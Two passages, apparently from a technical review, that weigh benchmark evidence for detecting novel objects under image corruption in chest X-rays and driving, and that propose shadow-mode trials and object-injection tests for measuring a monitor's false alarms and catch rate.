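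The chest X-ray benchmark of Yang, Zhou and Liu takes its altered images from other hospitals, so it provides some evidence from real equipment. But hospitals can differ in their patients and procedures as well as their machines, so the results do not show which difference lowered a detector's score. Imaging the same test object on several machines would isolate the effect of the equipment.

The evidence for driving is weaker. Lee and colleagues use driving to explain why known and new objects should appear in the same fog, and Peng and colleagues suggest CER would suit autonomous vehicles. But neither study tested a driving dataset, and both used only simulated corruption. A stronger test would be to record the same stretches of road in clear weather, rain and fog with one camera, then apply a threshold chosen only from the clear recordings.

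Engineers could first run the monitor alongside the existing system for several weeks, without letting it control anything, and record its alarms by weather, time of day and camera. This would reveal false alarms but very few missed objects. In the earlier example, the monitor misses 2 new objects among about 9,500 accepted frames, so a random check of 1,000 accepted frames would find only 0.2 missed objects on average. To measure the catch rate, engineers would have to introduce new objects themselves, for example by dropping pieces of glass into a food sorter or placing unfamiliar obstacles on a test track, and repeat the test under each condition in the specification.
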